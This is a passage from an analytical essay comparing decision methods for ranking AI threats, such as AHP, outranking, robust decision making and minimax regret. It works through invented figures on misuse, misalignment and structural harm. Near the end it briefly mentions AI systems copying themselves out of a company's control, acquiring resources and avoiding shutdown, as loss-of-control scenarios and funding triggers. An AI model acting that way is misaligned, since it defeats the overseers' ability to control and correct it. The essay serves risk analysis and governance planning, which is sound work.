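| B | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
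| Copy of B | 9, 1, 9 | – | 0.29 |

B ranks first initially, but adding an exact copy of B puts A on top. B is strong on the first criterion, where the equally strong copy cuts B's share from 9/11 (82%) to 9/20 (45%). A is strong on the second criterion, where the copy is weak, so A's share falls only from 82% to 75%. An analyst who split cyberattacks into attacks by criminals and by states, and gave both the same scores, could change the order of the other threats in the same way.

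Belton and Gear proposed dividing each value by the highest value on its criterion, so that the best option on each criterion always scores 1. This keeps B ahead in their example. But Saaty and Luis Vargas found a case where the revised method also reverses the ranking, and later fixes had counterexamples too.

Defenders of AHP have also argued that the reversal is legitimate. Saaty objected that an analyst shouldn't include identical options. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he argues that rank should sometimes change, for instance when a new option makes an existing one less scarce. In *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, Schoner (1991) replies that scarcity should be a criterion if it matters, and that options can have the same scores without being copies. Someone who prefers tennis to golf could add hiking to the list, give it the same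 scores as tennis, and find that AHP now recommends golf.

Schoner accepts that a new option can change a ranking by providing information. For example, a diner who doubts the chef orders steak instead of salmon. The diner then hears that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, concludes that the chef must be good and switches to salmon. If the frogs' legs run out, the diner still wants salmon. In AHP, the original ranking returns as soon as the analyst removes the extra option, so the change can't have come from anything the analyst learned.

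Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, replies that AHP scores are only estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. Scores of 0.45 and 0.47 are indeed too close to separate when the inputs are rough judgements, but measurement error can't be the cause of the reversal, because it also happens when every input is exact, as Schoner assumes. Schoner traces it to criterion weights that stay fixed while the scales beneath them change, the same mistake the analyst made when stretching the deaths scale.

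AHP can also be sensitive to how it converts words into numbers. In a NASA exercise, astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station near the Moon, saying only which feature in each pair was more important. NASA's manual converted "more important" into a ratio of 2. When Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, raised the ratio to 6 for six of the features, a table and a trash-removal system swapped ranks, although the astronauts' answers were unchanged. Replacing AHP's usual formula with a geometric mean prevents this kind of reversal. Experts on AI threats may also be able to say which of two harms is worse but not by how much, and the analyst's choice of ratio could then affect the ranking.

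### Outranking

With a weighted sum, a low score on one criterion can make up for a high score on another. Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy and colleagues developed in France in the 1960s, limit this. In the version known as ELECTRE I, the analyst compares every pair of options. For threats, one outranks another if it passes two tests:

1. The criteria on which it is at least as bad have a large enough combined weight.
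2. The other threat isn't far worse on any single criterion.

Suppose the panel requires a combined weight above 0.55 and allows a gap of at most 50 points. Misuse is worse on deaths, and the structural threat is worse on everything else. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, each has a combined weight of 0.5, so neither meets the weight requirement. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the structural threat reaches 0.6, but misuse is 60 points worse on deaths, which exceeds the allowed gap. Neither threat outranks the other with either set of weights.

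Outranking methods can call two threats incomparable, which is a fair description when the comparison depends on a contested value judgement. A weighted sum would hide that judgement behind a lead of a few points. But a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose, and outranking gives at most a ranking, which, as the Government Analysis Function points out, cannot be compared with costs. The thresholds used in outranking are also value judgements, and they are harder to explain than an exchange rate between deaths and elections. Mazurek and Calvo add that outranking methods can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

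Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) warn that different methods often give different answers to the same problem. In an example from Triantaphyllou and colleagues with three options and four criteria, adding the weighted values puts the second option ahead of the first by 22.0 to 21.5, while multiplying the values, each raised to the power of its weight, puts the first narrowly ahead. The weighted sum is the best default for ranking threats, provided the criteria are independent and the weights match the scales, because an outsider can see what each number means and recalculate the result with different weights.

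### Deliberative risk ranking

A group can also compare threats without calculating a total. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed because earlier rankings had described risks too differently for anyone to compare them or check whether another group would reach the same result. Specialists define the risks, choose the attributes that matter and describe each risk on a summary sheet in a standard format. Members of the public or other groups then study the sheets, discuss them and rank the risks. The researchers tested the method on an invented middle school with 22 health and safety risks. They also gave participants a large chart that ranked all 22 on each attribute separately, so that nobody would overlook one.

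Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested their method with 218 risk managers. The participants ranked the risks both by overall judgement and through a multi-attribute procedure, which derived a ranking from the importance they gave to each attribute. The two rankings agreed reasonably well, for individuals and for groups. Rankings were also similar across people and across groups, even where people disagreed about how much each attribute mattered.

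That last finding suggests that disagreement about values need not make ranking impossible. If one risk is worse than another on most attributes, people with different weights will still put them in the same order. AI threats may not fit this pattern. Misuse and the structural threat are each far worse than the other on one criterion, so their order depends on the weights. The participants also shared a profession and worked from agreed descriptions of the risks. A summary sheet for misalignment would have to give a probability range of 0.01% to 10%, and people could easily rank misalignment differently depending on which end they believed.

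The US Department of Homeland Security used an extended version of the method for threats that cross the country's borders, including terrorism, smuggling and invasive species. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the aim was to agree on which threats stood out from the rest. For AI threats, that is a more realistic goal than a complete ranking.

### A national decision, and the gap for AI

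The US Department of Energy used MCDA in the 1980s to compare five possible sites for burying nuclear waste, then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. *Multi-criteria analysis* reports that Keeney later checked whether a mixed set of sites could be better than the top three, since studying two very similar sites would waste money, but the fifth site still didn't qualify. Congress investigated, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits. The investigators supported the MCDA but found the department's decision process flawed.

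Officials still chose the site that ranked last, but the analysis let everyone see that they had done so. Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt later recommended that analysts of such projects include the objectives of the main interest groups, state every value judgement openly and have independent experts review the work.

No published multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) appears to cover misuse, misalignment and structural threats together. The closest large study, the 2025 Delphi survey, combined deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy in a single severity scale, so readers can't apply their own weights. Google DeepMind gave reasons for concentrating on misuse and misalignment but no explicit weights. Outsiders can dispute those reasons, but they can't calculate how much more weight self-government would need for the priorities to change.

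### Whose weights should count?

In the Delphi survey, Saeri and colleagues also asked who should deal with AI risks and who would suffer from them. The experts gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable. If only the responsible organisations set the weights, they will decide how much to count harms that fall mainly on others. A developer may also have a commercial reason to give structural harm a low weight, because reducing it could mean slowing down or accepting new rules.

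*Multi-criteria analysis* says that whose preferences count is ultimately a political choice, and suggests that a sound aim for public decisions is to reflect the informed preferences of the population as a whole. Few people have informed preferences about AI catastrophes, so an organiser would have to give them time and information to form some. One way to do this is deliberative mapping, in which citizens and specialists assess the same options in parallel, each by their own priorities, and then meet. STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* mentions British projects that used it on the shortage of donor kidneys and on radioactive waste. For AI threats, comparing the two groups' assessments would show whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

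When groups disagree about weights, averaging them can decide the ranking without anyone noticing. The average of the panel's two sets is 0.45 for deaths, 0.2 for economic loss and 0.35 for self-government. This gives severity scores of 49.5 for misuse and 52.5 for the structural threat, so the structural threat ranks higher, contrary to the weights of the members who put deaths first. The panel should instead carry both sets through the analysis and report both results. It should also set the weights before seeing the totals, which requires knowing only the top and bottom of each scale. Otherwise, members may choose weights that produce the ranking they already want.

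Explicit weights show where people disagree about values, which sometimes helps them resolve the dispute. Managers at the British computer company ICL wanted to cancel a project, while its developers wanted to finish it. An MCDA confirmed that the two positions were irreconcilable. The group then used it to design new options that kept the advantages of both, and agreed on a joint venture and partial sale. If no such option had existed, the MCDA could not have determined who was right. Similarly, better scores would not settle a disagreement with someone who thinks democracy is worth any number of lives, because that view does not rest on a scoring error.

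### Extinction and future generations

Extinction is the hardest harm to fit into a weighted sum, because some people hold that no amount of prosperity or freedom could compensate for it. A weighted sum also assumes that the value of each criterion is independent of the others, but self-government has no value if nobody is alive to enjoy it. *Multi-criteria analysis* mentions models that multiply scores, so that a very low score on one criterion pulls down the overall score regardless of the others. An analyst could score everything except extinction as usual and then multiply the result by the probability that humanity survives.

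This rules out accepting certain extinction in exchange for other benefits, but it still allows accepting a small chance of it. Suppose policy A leaves a 1% chance of extinction and policy B a 3% chance, and that society, if it survives, scores 60 under A and 62 under B. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives 59.4 for A and 60.1 for B, so a slightly better life for the survivors outweighs an extra 2 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone who finds that unacceptable could set a maximum probability of extinction and reject any policy that exceeds it. The maximum can't be zero, because every policy, including doing nothing, leaves some chance of extinction.

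The weighting also depends heavily on whether people who don't yet exist count. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If humanity would otherwise go on to include another 800 billion, an analyst who counts them equally will treat extinction as about 100 times worse than one who counts only people alive today. Discounting the future by 1% a year would remove most of the difference, because a life 500 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of a life today.

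How much future people count could decide the ranking for the sceptic in the invented example, who puts misalignment at 0.01%. The scores here use the panel's weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and assume that one in ten misalignment catastrophes would end in extinction. If only living people count, misalignment has an expected score of about 3, far below the structural threat's 14.7. If the 800 billion future people count as much as living people, the score rises to about 163, and the sceptic ranks misalignment first without thinking it any more likely. Surveys can't settle how much future people should count, because only people alive today can answer them.

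### Priorities that survive a change of weights

A funder can support work that helps on every criterion without settling how to weight them. Independent testing before release may qualify, if it catches both misaligned systems and systems that would help attackers. Alignment research is a less clear case because it might increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that preventing catastrophic misuse of aligned systems will also require safeguards that are hard to break, methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance. A funder could pay for these alongside alignment research, so that reducing the risk of misalignment doesn't increase the risk of misuse.

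When no option is best on every criterion, the funder can compare the options under each set of weights that someone affected would seriously defend, and fund the work that ranks first under all of them. In the panel's example, the structural threat has a higher expected loss than misuse under any weights, so the members can agree on that ranking while still disagreeing about which threat would be worse if it happened.

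Other choices need a decision about values. Suppose a government could prevent an expected 20,000 deaths from AI misuse by monitoring everyone's use of AI, but the programme had a 10% chance of ending free elections in one large democracy. People who equate that loss with 150,000 deaths would put the expected harm at 15,000 deaths and approve the programme. Those who equate it with 250,000 would put the expected harm at 25,000 and reject it. Forecasters could improve the estimates of 20,000 deaths and 10%, and a large enough revision would lead both groups to the same decision. If the estimates are already right, the groups will keep disagreeing until someone with the authority decides how many deaths to treat as equivalent to the loss of free elections.

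## What can be chosen when no probabilities are agreed?

Even a panel that agrees on its weights has to multiply each harm by a disputed probability. A funder can avoid that step by comparing programmes of work instead of threats, and checking how each would do under many assumptions. Someone who puts the probability of misalignment at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 10% may still agree on a programme that does tolerably well whichever is right. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for finding such programmes. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it, and planners have used it for water supply, flood risk and defence.

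*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as ordinary risk analysis run backwards. An ordinary analysis starts with a forecast and works out the best plan for it, while an RDM analysis starts with a plan and looks for the assumptions under which it would fail. Starting with a forecast can lead to deadlock if people argue about it, or to overconfidence if they trust it too much. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the British government, which ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020. Its plans made no allowance for a disease spread by people without symptoms, and they worked badly against COVID-19.

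### The steps of an RDM analysis

The people involved in the decision first list the uncertainties, the options and the measures of success, and analysts supply a model that links them. A funder of AI safety work might list how fast AI improves, how much it helps attackers and how often training gives AI systems unintended goals. The options would be programmes of work, and the measure of success might be the harm averted, with a minimum below which a programme counts as a failure. The model only has to calculate what would follow from each set of assumptions, not predict the future.

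As in the Monte Carlo simulation of the pathogen example, a computer then picks a value for every uncertainty, runs the model for each option, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. But in RDM the draws only have to cover the plausible range, not reflect how likely anyone thinks each value is, so a plan that fails in 400 of 1,000 simulated futures doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of failing.

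The next step, scenario discovery, is to find out what the failures have in common. The usual algorithm is PRIM, the patient rule induction method. As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, it starts with a box that contains all the futures and repeatedly cuts a slice from one edge, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest concentration of failures. *REDS* (2019) gives the two standard measures of a box:

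coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose that a programme of alignment research fails in 400 of 1,000 simulated futures, and that the algorithm cuts the box down in three stages:

| Futures in the box | Number | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 100% | 40% |
| AI helps attackers greatly | 500 | 340 | 85% | 68% |
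| and unintended goals are rare | 300 | 240 | 60% | 80% |
| and governments respond slowly | 150 | 144 | 36% | 96% |

In the last box the programme almost always fails, but the box leaves out nearly two thirds of the failures. Each added condition also makes the box harder to explain. PRIM produces the whole sequence of boxes, and a person chooses one. Another algorithm, CART, often scores better on coverage and density, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

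People then use the description of the failures to improve the plan. Here, the funder might add safeguards against misuse to the alignment research, run the model again and see how many failures remain. The process ends when the people involved accept the remaining weaknesses or decide that removing them would cost too much.

### A water plan for Southern California

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier, adopted a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan ignored climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test it in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, the agency's success in meeting its targets and other factors. In nearly 120 cases, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

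The failures resulted from a combination of three of the six uncertain factors: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the ground, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imports. The plan would do reasonably well if only one or two of these happened. People who doubted the climate forecasts could accept this result because it identified the plan's weakness without assigning a probability to the climate change.

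RAND then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones. In an adaptive plan, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take further measures if the gap passed a set level. Adding these checks to the 2005 plan, with the same early investments, cut the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. More recycling and storage of surplus water for dry years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Making every early improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out.

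Most of the gain therefore came from the agency's ability to revise its plan. That depends on a water shortage developing slowly enough to measure and on the agency acting once it sees the gap, whereas an AI threat may give less warning.

### Regret in three futures

A funder without a detailed model can still compare options across a few contrasting futures. Suppose the funder with $10 million considers three futures, each dominated by one class of threat. The options are alignment research, safeguards against misuse, institutional work on laws and international agreements, and a mix of all three. The invented figures below show points of harm averted, with a point worth the same in every future. The figures in brackets are regrets, which measure how far an option falls short of the best option for that future.

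| Option | Misuse future | Misalignment future | Structural future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 (40) | 60 (0) | 5 (35) | 40 |
| Misuse safeguards | 50 (0) | 10 (50) | 5 (35) | 50 |
| Institutional work | 15 (35) | 15 (45) | 40 (0) | 45 |
| Mixed programme | 35 (15) | 40 (20) | 25 (15) | 20 |

A funder using the minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the mix. The mix isn't the best option in any of the three futures, so a funder who chose the best programme for the most likely future would never pick it.

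Suppose the misalignment future has probability p and the other two are equally likely. The average harm averted is then 7.5 + 52.5p for alignment research and 30 + 10p for the mix. Alignment research does better only if p is above about 53%, so two people who put p at 10% and 50% could both support the mix.

The result depends more on the assumption that each kind of work has diminishing returns. The mix does well because the first few million dollars in each field pay for the best projects. If every dollar in a field did the same amount of good, an equal three-way split would avert only 25, 28.3 and 16.7 points in the three futures. Its largest regret, 31.7, would still be lower than that of any single programme. But if the three futures were equally likely, it would avert 23.3 points on average, compared with 25 for alignment research. With constant returns, someone who cares only about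 the average never gains by mixing, because a mixture can't have a higher average than its best component.

The mix would still beat alignment research on average if diminishing returns provided just over a sixth of the gain in the table. But it could do worse than the equal split if projects need a minimum size. For example, a third of the budget is too little to open a laboratory that costs $5 million. A funder should therefore ask experts how much the first and last million in each field would achieve, as well as how likely each future is.

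### Regret applied to climate policy

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used minimax regret on a much larger problem. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated carbon emissions by 2050 and limited peak warming to 2.2°C on average. When they instead gave every model the same probability and chose the policy with the best average result, emissions ended nearly thirty years later.

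The minimax policy is strict because emitting too much can do far more damage than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced about four times the average regret of emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Rennels and colleagues also found that the policy with the lowest average regret ended emissions in 2050 too. They take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on the worst cases. However, if regret and results are in the same units and all futures count equally, the option with the lowest average regret always has the best average result. In the AI table, for instance, the average regrets are 25, 28.3, 26.7 and 16.7, which rank the options in the same order as their average harm averted. The thirty-year gap between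 the climate policy with the lowest average regret and the one with the best average result must therefore have some other cause, such as the units of regret or the limited set of 100 candidates.

### Maximin, info-gap and imprecise probabilities

Maximin is an older and more cautious rule that selects the option with the best worst result. In their worst futures, alignment research and misuse safeguards each avert only 5 points, institutional work averts 15, and the mix averts 25, so maximin selects the mix. Because only the worst result counts, an option that averted 24 points in one future and 1,000 in the others would still rank below the mix.

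Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option stops being good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls the underlying principle robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be satisfactory and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the funder's best estimate for the misalignment future is 70%, and an average of 32 points would be good enough. At that estimate, alignment research averts 44 points and the mix averts 37. But alignment research misses the target if the probability is below 47%, while the mix meets it down to 20%. The mix can therefore withstand an error of 50 percentage points, compared with 23 for alignment research. If the funder required 38 points, the mix would fail even at the best estimate, and alignment research would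 be the better choice.

The main criticism of info-gap theory is that it tests options only locally, around the best estimate. An option that fails 23 points from the estimate but works everywhere else would lose to one that works up to 24 points away and fails everywhere beyond. Under deep uncertainty the estimate may be far off, so the cases that matter could be distant ones. Defenders can reply that an analyst may start from several estimates. For a sceptic who puts the misalignment future at 25%, alignment research averts only 21 points and the mix 32.5, so the mix passes from both starting points, though barely from the sceptic's. This works if the camps' estimates cover the range of reasonable views, but RDM is safer because it covers the whole range from the start.

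With imprecise probabilities, the parties agree on a range instead of a number. Suppose they agree only that the misalignment future has a probability between 20% and 70%, and that the other two futures are equally likely. Alignment research then averts an average of 18 to 44 points, depending on the probability, and the mix averts 32 to 37. The mix beats misuse safeguards and institutional work at every probability in the range, so the funder can drop both as stand-alone programmes. To choose between alignment research and the mix, the funder needs another rule, such as taking the option with the highest minimum average, which is the mix.

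The rules agree less if the mix isn't available:

| Rule | Choice without the mix | Choice with the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Best average, equal probabilities | Alignment research | Mix |
| Minimax regret | Alignment research | Mix |
| Maximin | Institutional work | Mix |
| Info-gap (estimate 70%, target 32) | Alignment research | Mix |
| Imprecise probabilities (20–70%) | Alignment research or institutional work | Alignment research or mix |

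A good new option can make the choice of rule less important, so RDM analysts put a lot of effort into revising the options.

### Do the futures contain hidden probabilities?

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's uncertainty always takes the form of probabilities, object that these methods implicitly assign probabilities through the choice of futures. Suppose the analyst divides the misalignment future into three versions with the same figures, making five futures. Alignment research now averts an average of 39 points and the mix 36, so alignment research moves into first place without any new evidence. An RDM analyst who counts failures has the same problem, because the count depends on how many futures of each kind the computer draws.

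Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem, because copies of a future don't change the worst result or the largest regret. But they depend on which futures are listed, and leaving one out as too far-fetched is a judgement about its probability. Minimax regret can also imply specific probabilities. With constant returns, the split that minimises the largest regret is about 45% for alignment research, 31% for misuse safeguards and 24% for institutional work. A Bayesian who gave the misuse, misalignment and structural futures probabilities of 37%, 30% and 33% would find no better split. The funder never stated these probabilities, which come from the payoffs in the table, not from evidence about AI.

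An analyst could consider every possible way of dividing probability among the three futures instead of choosing one. The original mix is best for 47% of these divisions, alignment research for 22%, institutional work for 16% and misuse safeguards for 14%. These percentages still depend on a kind of probability judgement, because they count every division equally.

The best approach is to report the probability at which the choice changes, so that readers can compare it with their own estimate. RAND did this in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Its analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money depended most on two of them: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress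 would pay for. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay for none, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about compensation reversed that conclusion, and Congress renewed the guarantee. A Bayesian can also use such a result by adding probabilities at the end.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the worry about hidden probabilities and the question of why anyone should settle for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. Schwartz and colleagues answer that trying to maximise under deep uncertainty may be self-deceptive. A two-point advantage means little if the figures could be wrong by twenty. This is a good reason to ignore small differences, but if two options are satisfactory and one is far better, the funder should still choose that one.

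Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the order of the others. Suppose someone proposes an emergency tax on AI companies that averts 55 points in the structural future and nothing in the other two. Its largest regret is 60, the worst on the list. But it raises the best result in the structural future from 40 to 55, which raises the largest regret of alignment research from 40 to 50. The largest regret of institutional work stays at 45, so institutional work now ranks above alignment research. If the tax averted 75 points, institutional work would also overtake the mix.

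This is rank reversal, as in the analytic hierarchy process. Defenders can reply that a better option reveals how much harm was avoidable, so failing to avert it becomes more regrettable. This reply is reasonable only if the funder could have chosen the tax. A fixed target avoids rank reversal. Only the mix averts at least 25 points in every future, and adding the tax to the list doesn't change that.

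### When one extreme future decides everything

Critics of expected loss complain that the largest number tends to determine the whole ranking. *How to think about an uncertain future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to rough calculations by people who care little about the uncertainty as long as the numbers "tend to infinity". Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in a billion to an outcome that would prevent 800 trillion people from ever existing. Its expected loss is 800,000 lives, more than six times that of misuse in the invented example. If the probability were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be 800 lives. No evidence can distinguish between those two probabilities, yet the choice between them would determine the ranking.

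Minimax regret and maximin don't solve this problem, and can make it worse. The regret table avoided it by counting a point of harm as equal in every future. Suppose the figures are instead percentages of the death tolls in the invented example: 2 million for misuse, 800 million for misalignment and the equivalent of 50,000 for the structural threat. The largest regret for the mix is then 160 million deaths (20% of 800 million), which is 200 times the largest regret for alignment research, 800,000 deaths (40% of 2 million), so minimax regret picks alignment research. Maximin does too if the funder looks at the deaths that remain. Neither rule uses probabilities, so both would make the same choice even if misalignment had a one-in-a-billion chance.

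Expected loss at least gives a large harm less weight when it is improbable. With the example's probabilities of 6% for misuse and 30% for the structural threat, alignment research averts more expected deaths than the mix if the probability of misalignment is above about 0.02%. The sceptic, who puts it at 0.01%, would choose the mix, but most of the disputed range favours alignment research.

It is sometimes reasonable to let an extreme future decide. A method that hid the difference between 2 million deaths and 800 million would have the same range compression as the risk matrix. The funder should check how much of the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can defend. At a 4% probability of misalignment, alignment research would still beat the mix even if misalignment's expected loss were nearly 200 times smaller. But the one-in-a-billion future would no longer rank above misuse if its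 probability were only seven times smaller. A funder has good reason to act on the first result and set the second aside until someone can describe a pathway to that future and find evidence for it.

### Plans with trigger points

An adaptive plan includes signals to watch and changes to make if they appear. Suppose the funder spends half the budget on the mix, waits for a signal about which future is coming, and then spends the rest on the best programme for that future. For simplicity, suppose also that each half does half as much good as the full budget would. If the signal is right, the plan averts 42.5, 50 and 32.5 points in the three futures, and its largest regret is 10, half that of the mix.

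If a false signal led the funder to move the money to misuse safeguards in the misalignment future, the plan would avert only 25 points, for a regret of 35. The signal has to be right about 63% of the time for the plan to do better on average than the unchanged mix in every future. It also has to come early enough, because if the catastrophe came before the funder spent the second half, the largest regret would be 40, the same as for alignment research alone.

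Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers in their policies, committing to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back when it passes a capability threshold. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these triggers are too narrow because they work within one company and treat each hazard separately. They don't clearly cover an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories.

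A trigger in one company's policy can also depend on what its rivals do. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by competitors, but if every company waits for the others, none will slow down. In experiments on climate cooperation, people invest less in preventing a disaster when they don't know where the threshold lies, which suggests a similar danger. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They could then find gaps and conflicts between their plans before a crisis. The registry wouldn't make the triggers accurate, and Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms would damage trust and missed signals would let harm build up.

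### How far these methods have reached AI policy

RAND lists robust decision making (RDM) alongside info-gap theory and adaptive policy pathways as methods for deep uncertainty, but nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of AI threats. A full analysis would have to calculate each option's results with a model, simulate many futures, search for the conditions in which options fail, and revise the options. Most AI work that uses the language of robustness does none of these.

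RAND's own strategy papers mostly argue from documents, history or theory. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) draws on existing strategy documents to set out six types of national strategy and several "no-regret" steps. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It recommends keeping later options open and taking measures to avoid disaster whatever course artificial general intelligence takes, such as making the AI industry more resilient. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urges security officials to be ready to adapt their plans to events. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a mathematical model, but the model is a game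 used to find rival powers' likely moves, not to test a policy over many futures.

These papers share RDM's aims, and their advice may well be right, but their arguments don't show how many futures a strategy would work in, or which one would make it fail. The same is true of most "no-regrets" lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting where about 80 people looked for steps worth taking without confident predictions. Its options include independent testing of AI systems, contingency plans, information-sharing with developers, a coordination centre for the whole US government, and signposts that show when AI has gained strategically important abilities.

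"No-regret" here means useful in many futures. This is weaker than the technical sense, in which an option has no regret only if it is the best choice in every future. Money spent on a coordination centre, for example, can't be spent on alignment research, which might help more in some futures. The lists would be more useful if they gave the cost of each step and the future in which it would help least.

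Mengesha and colleagues come closest to applying RDM to AI. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, the use of AI in biology, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Within each, they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, by combining features such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether AI acts without human approval. They then rate whether a government capability, such as shutting down a deployed AI system, would help in each scenario, whether it could do damage, and whether anything could replace it.

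In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do this in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system. Coordination therefore seems almost always useful but rarely sufficient. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that built only the top few might still fail.

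The pilot's results are tentative, because the research team assigned the ratings itself and no capability had more than two raters. The pilot also had no model to calculate how a crisis would unfold. Mengesha and colleagues admit that without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. In an American set of 15 planning scenarios that they cite, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their method gives a priority order but doesn't set a budget or specify when a government should act.

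A full RDM analysis would be a sensible next step for misuse, where quantified risk models already exist. Analysts could run SaferAI's ransomware model with a wide range of values for each input and see when a safeguard stops being worth its cost. For misalignment and structural threats, they would first have to build simple models that link programmes of work to harm. People would dispute those models, so analysts should use several and look for options that do well in most of them.

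### A programme for AI safety work

A funder can start with measures that help against more than one class of threat, such as independent testing before release. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend agreeing before a crisis which government body will lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, which costs little. Such measures still need testing for side effects. A government centre that collects information about every AI developer, for example, could help contain a runaway system but could also concentrate power.

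The rest of the budget should go to a mix of specialised work unless strong evidence supports one future, or there is a defensible case that one harm is so much larger than the others that it should dominate. The shares don't have to be equal. Someone who finds the figure of 800 million deaths credible has reason to put most of the money into alignment research, while keeping some misuse and institutional projects where the first dollars do the most good.

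The funder can also hold back some money and decide in advance what would release it. Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down would be a reason to spend it on alignment and control. A controlled trial in which AI greatly improved novices' success with a harmless stand-in for a pathogen would be a reason to fund misuse safeguards. If several developers shortened their safety testing to keep up with rivals, institutional work would become more urgent. Each trigger needs a threshold, a person to check it and a set sum to release when the threshold is reached, so that the funder doesn't start arguing about probabilities again when the evidence arrives.

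## Does a higher-ranked threat deserve more work?

The value of another unit of work depends on how large the threat is and how much of it that unit removes. In the invented example, the expected loss is 32 million deaths for misalignment, 120,000 for misuse and the equivalent of 15,000 for the structural threat. Suppose one more unit of work would remove 0.01% of the misalignment loss, 5% of the misuse loss or 1% of the structural loss, depending on which threat it addresses. It would avert 3,200 expected deaths from misalignment, 6,000 from misuse or the equivalent of 150 from the structural threat. The next unit does the most good on misuse, even though the expected loss from misalignment is about 267 times as large.

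The dispute about the probability of misalignment matters more here than in the ranking by size. Misalignment ranked first by size at any probability above 0.015%, but here it ranks first only above 7.5%. The disputed range is 0.01% to 10%, so only people whose estimates are near the top of it would put the next unit of work into misalignment. The order also depends on tractability, which nobody can measure accurately. If a unit of work removed 0.02% of the misalignment loss instead of 0.01%, misalignment would rank first at the original probability of 4%.

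### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders often split this calculation into three factors. Importance is the good done by removing 1% of a threat's loss. Neglectedness reflects how little work people already do on the threat. One more unit of work adds 10% to a field of ten units but only 0.1% to a field of a thousand. The third factor is the share of the loss that a 1% increase in work removes. Funders usually call this tractability too, but the table below calls it "responsiveness" to distinguish it from the broader measure, the share of a threat that one unit of work removes. The table's figures are invented to match the example.

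| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: deaths averted by removing 1% of the loss | 320,000 | 1,200 | 150 |
| Responsiveness: % of the loss removed by 1% more work | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
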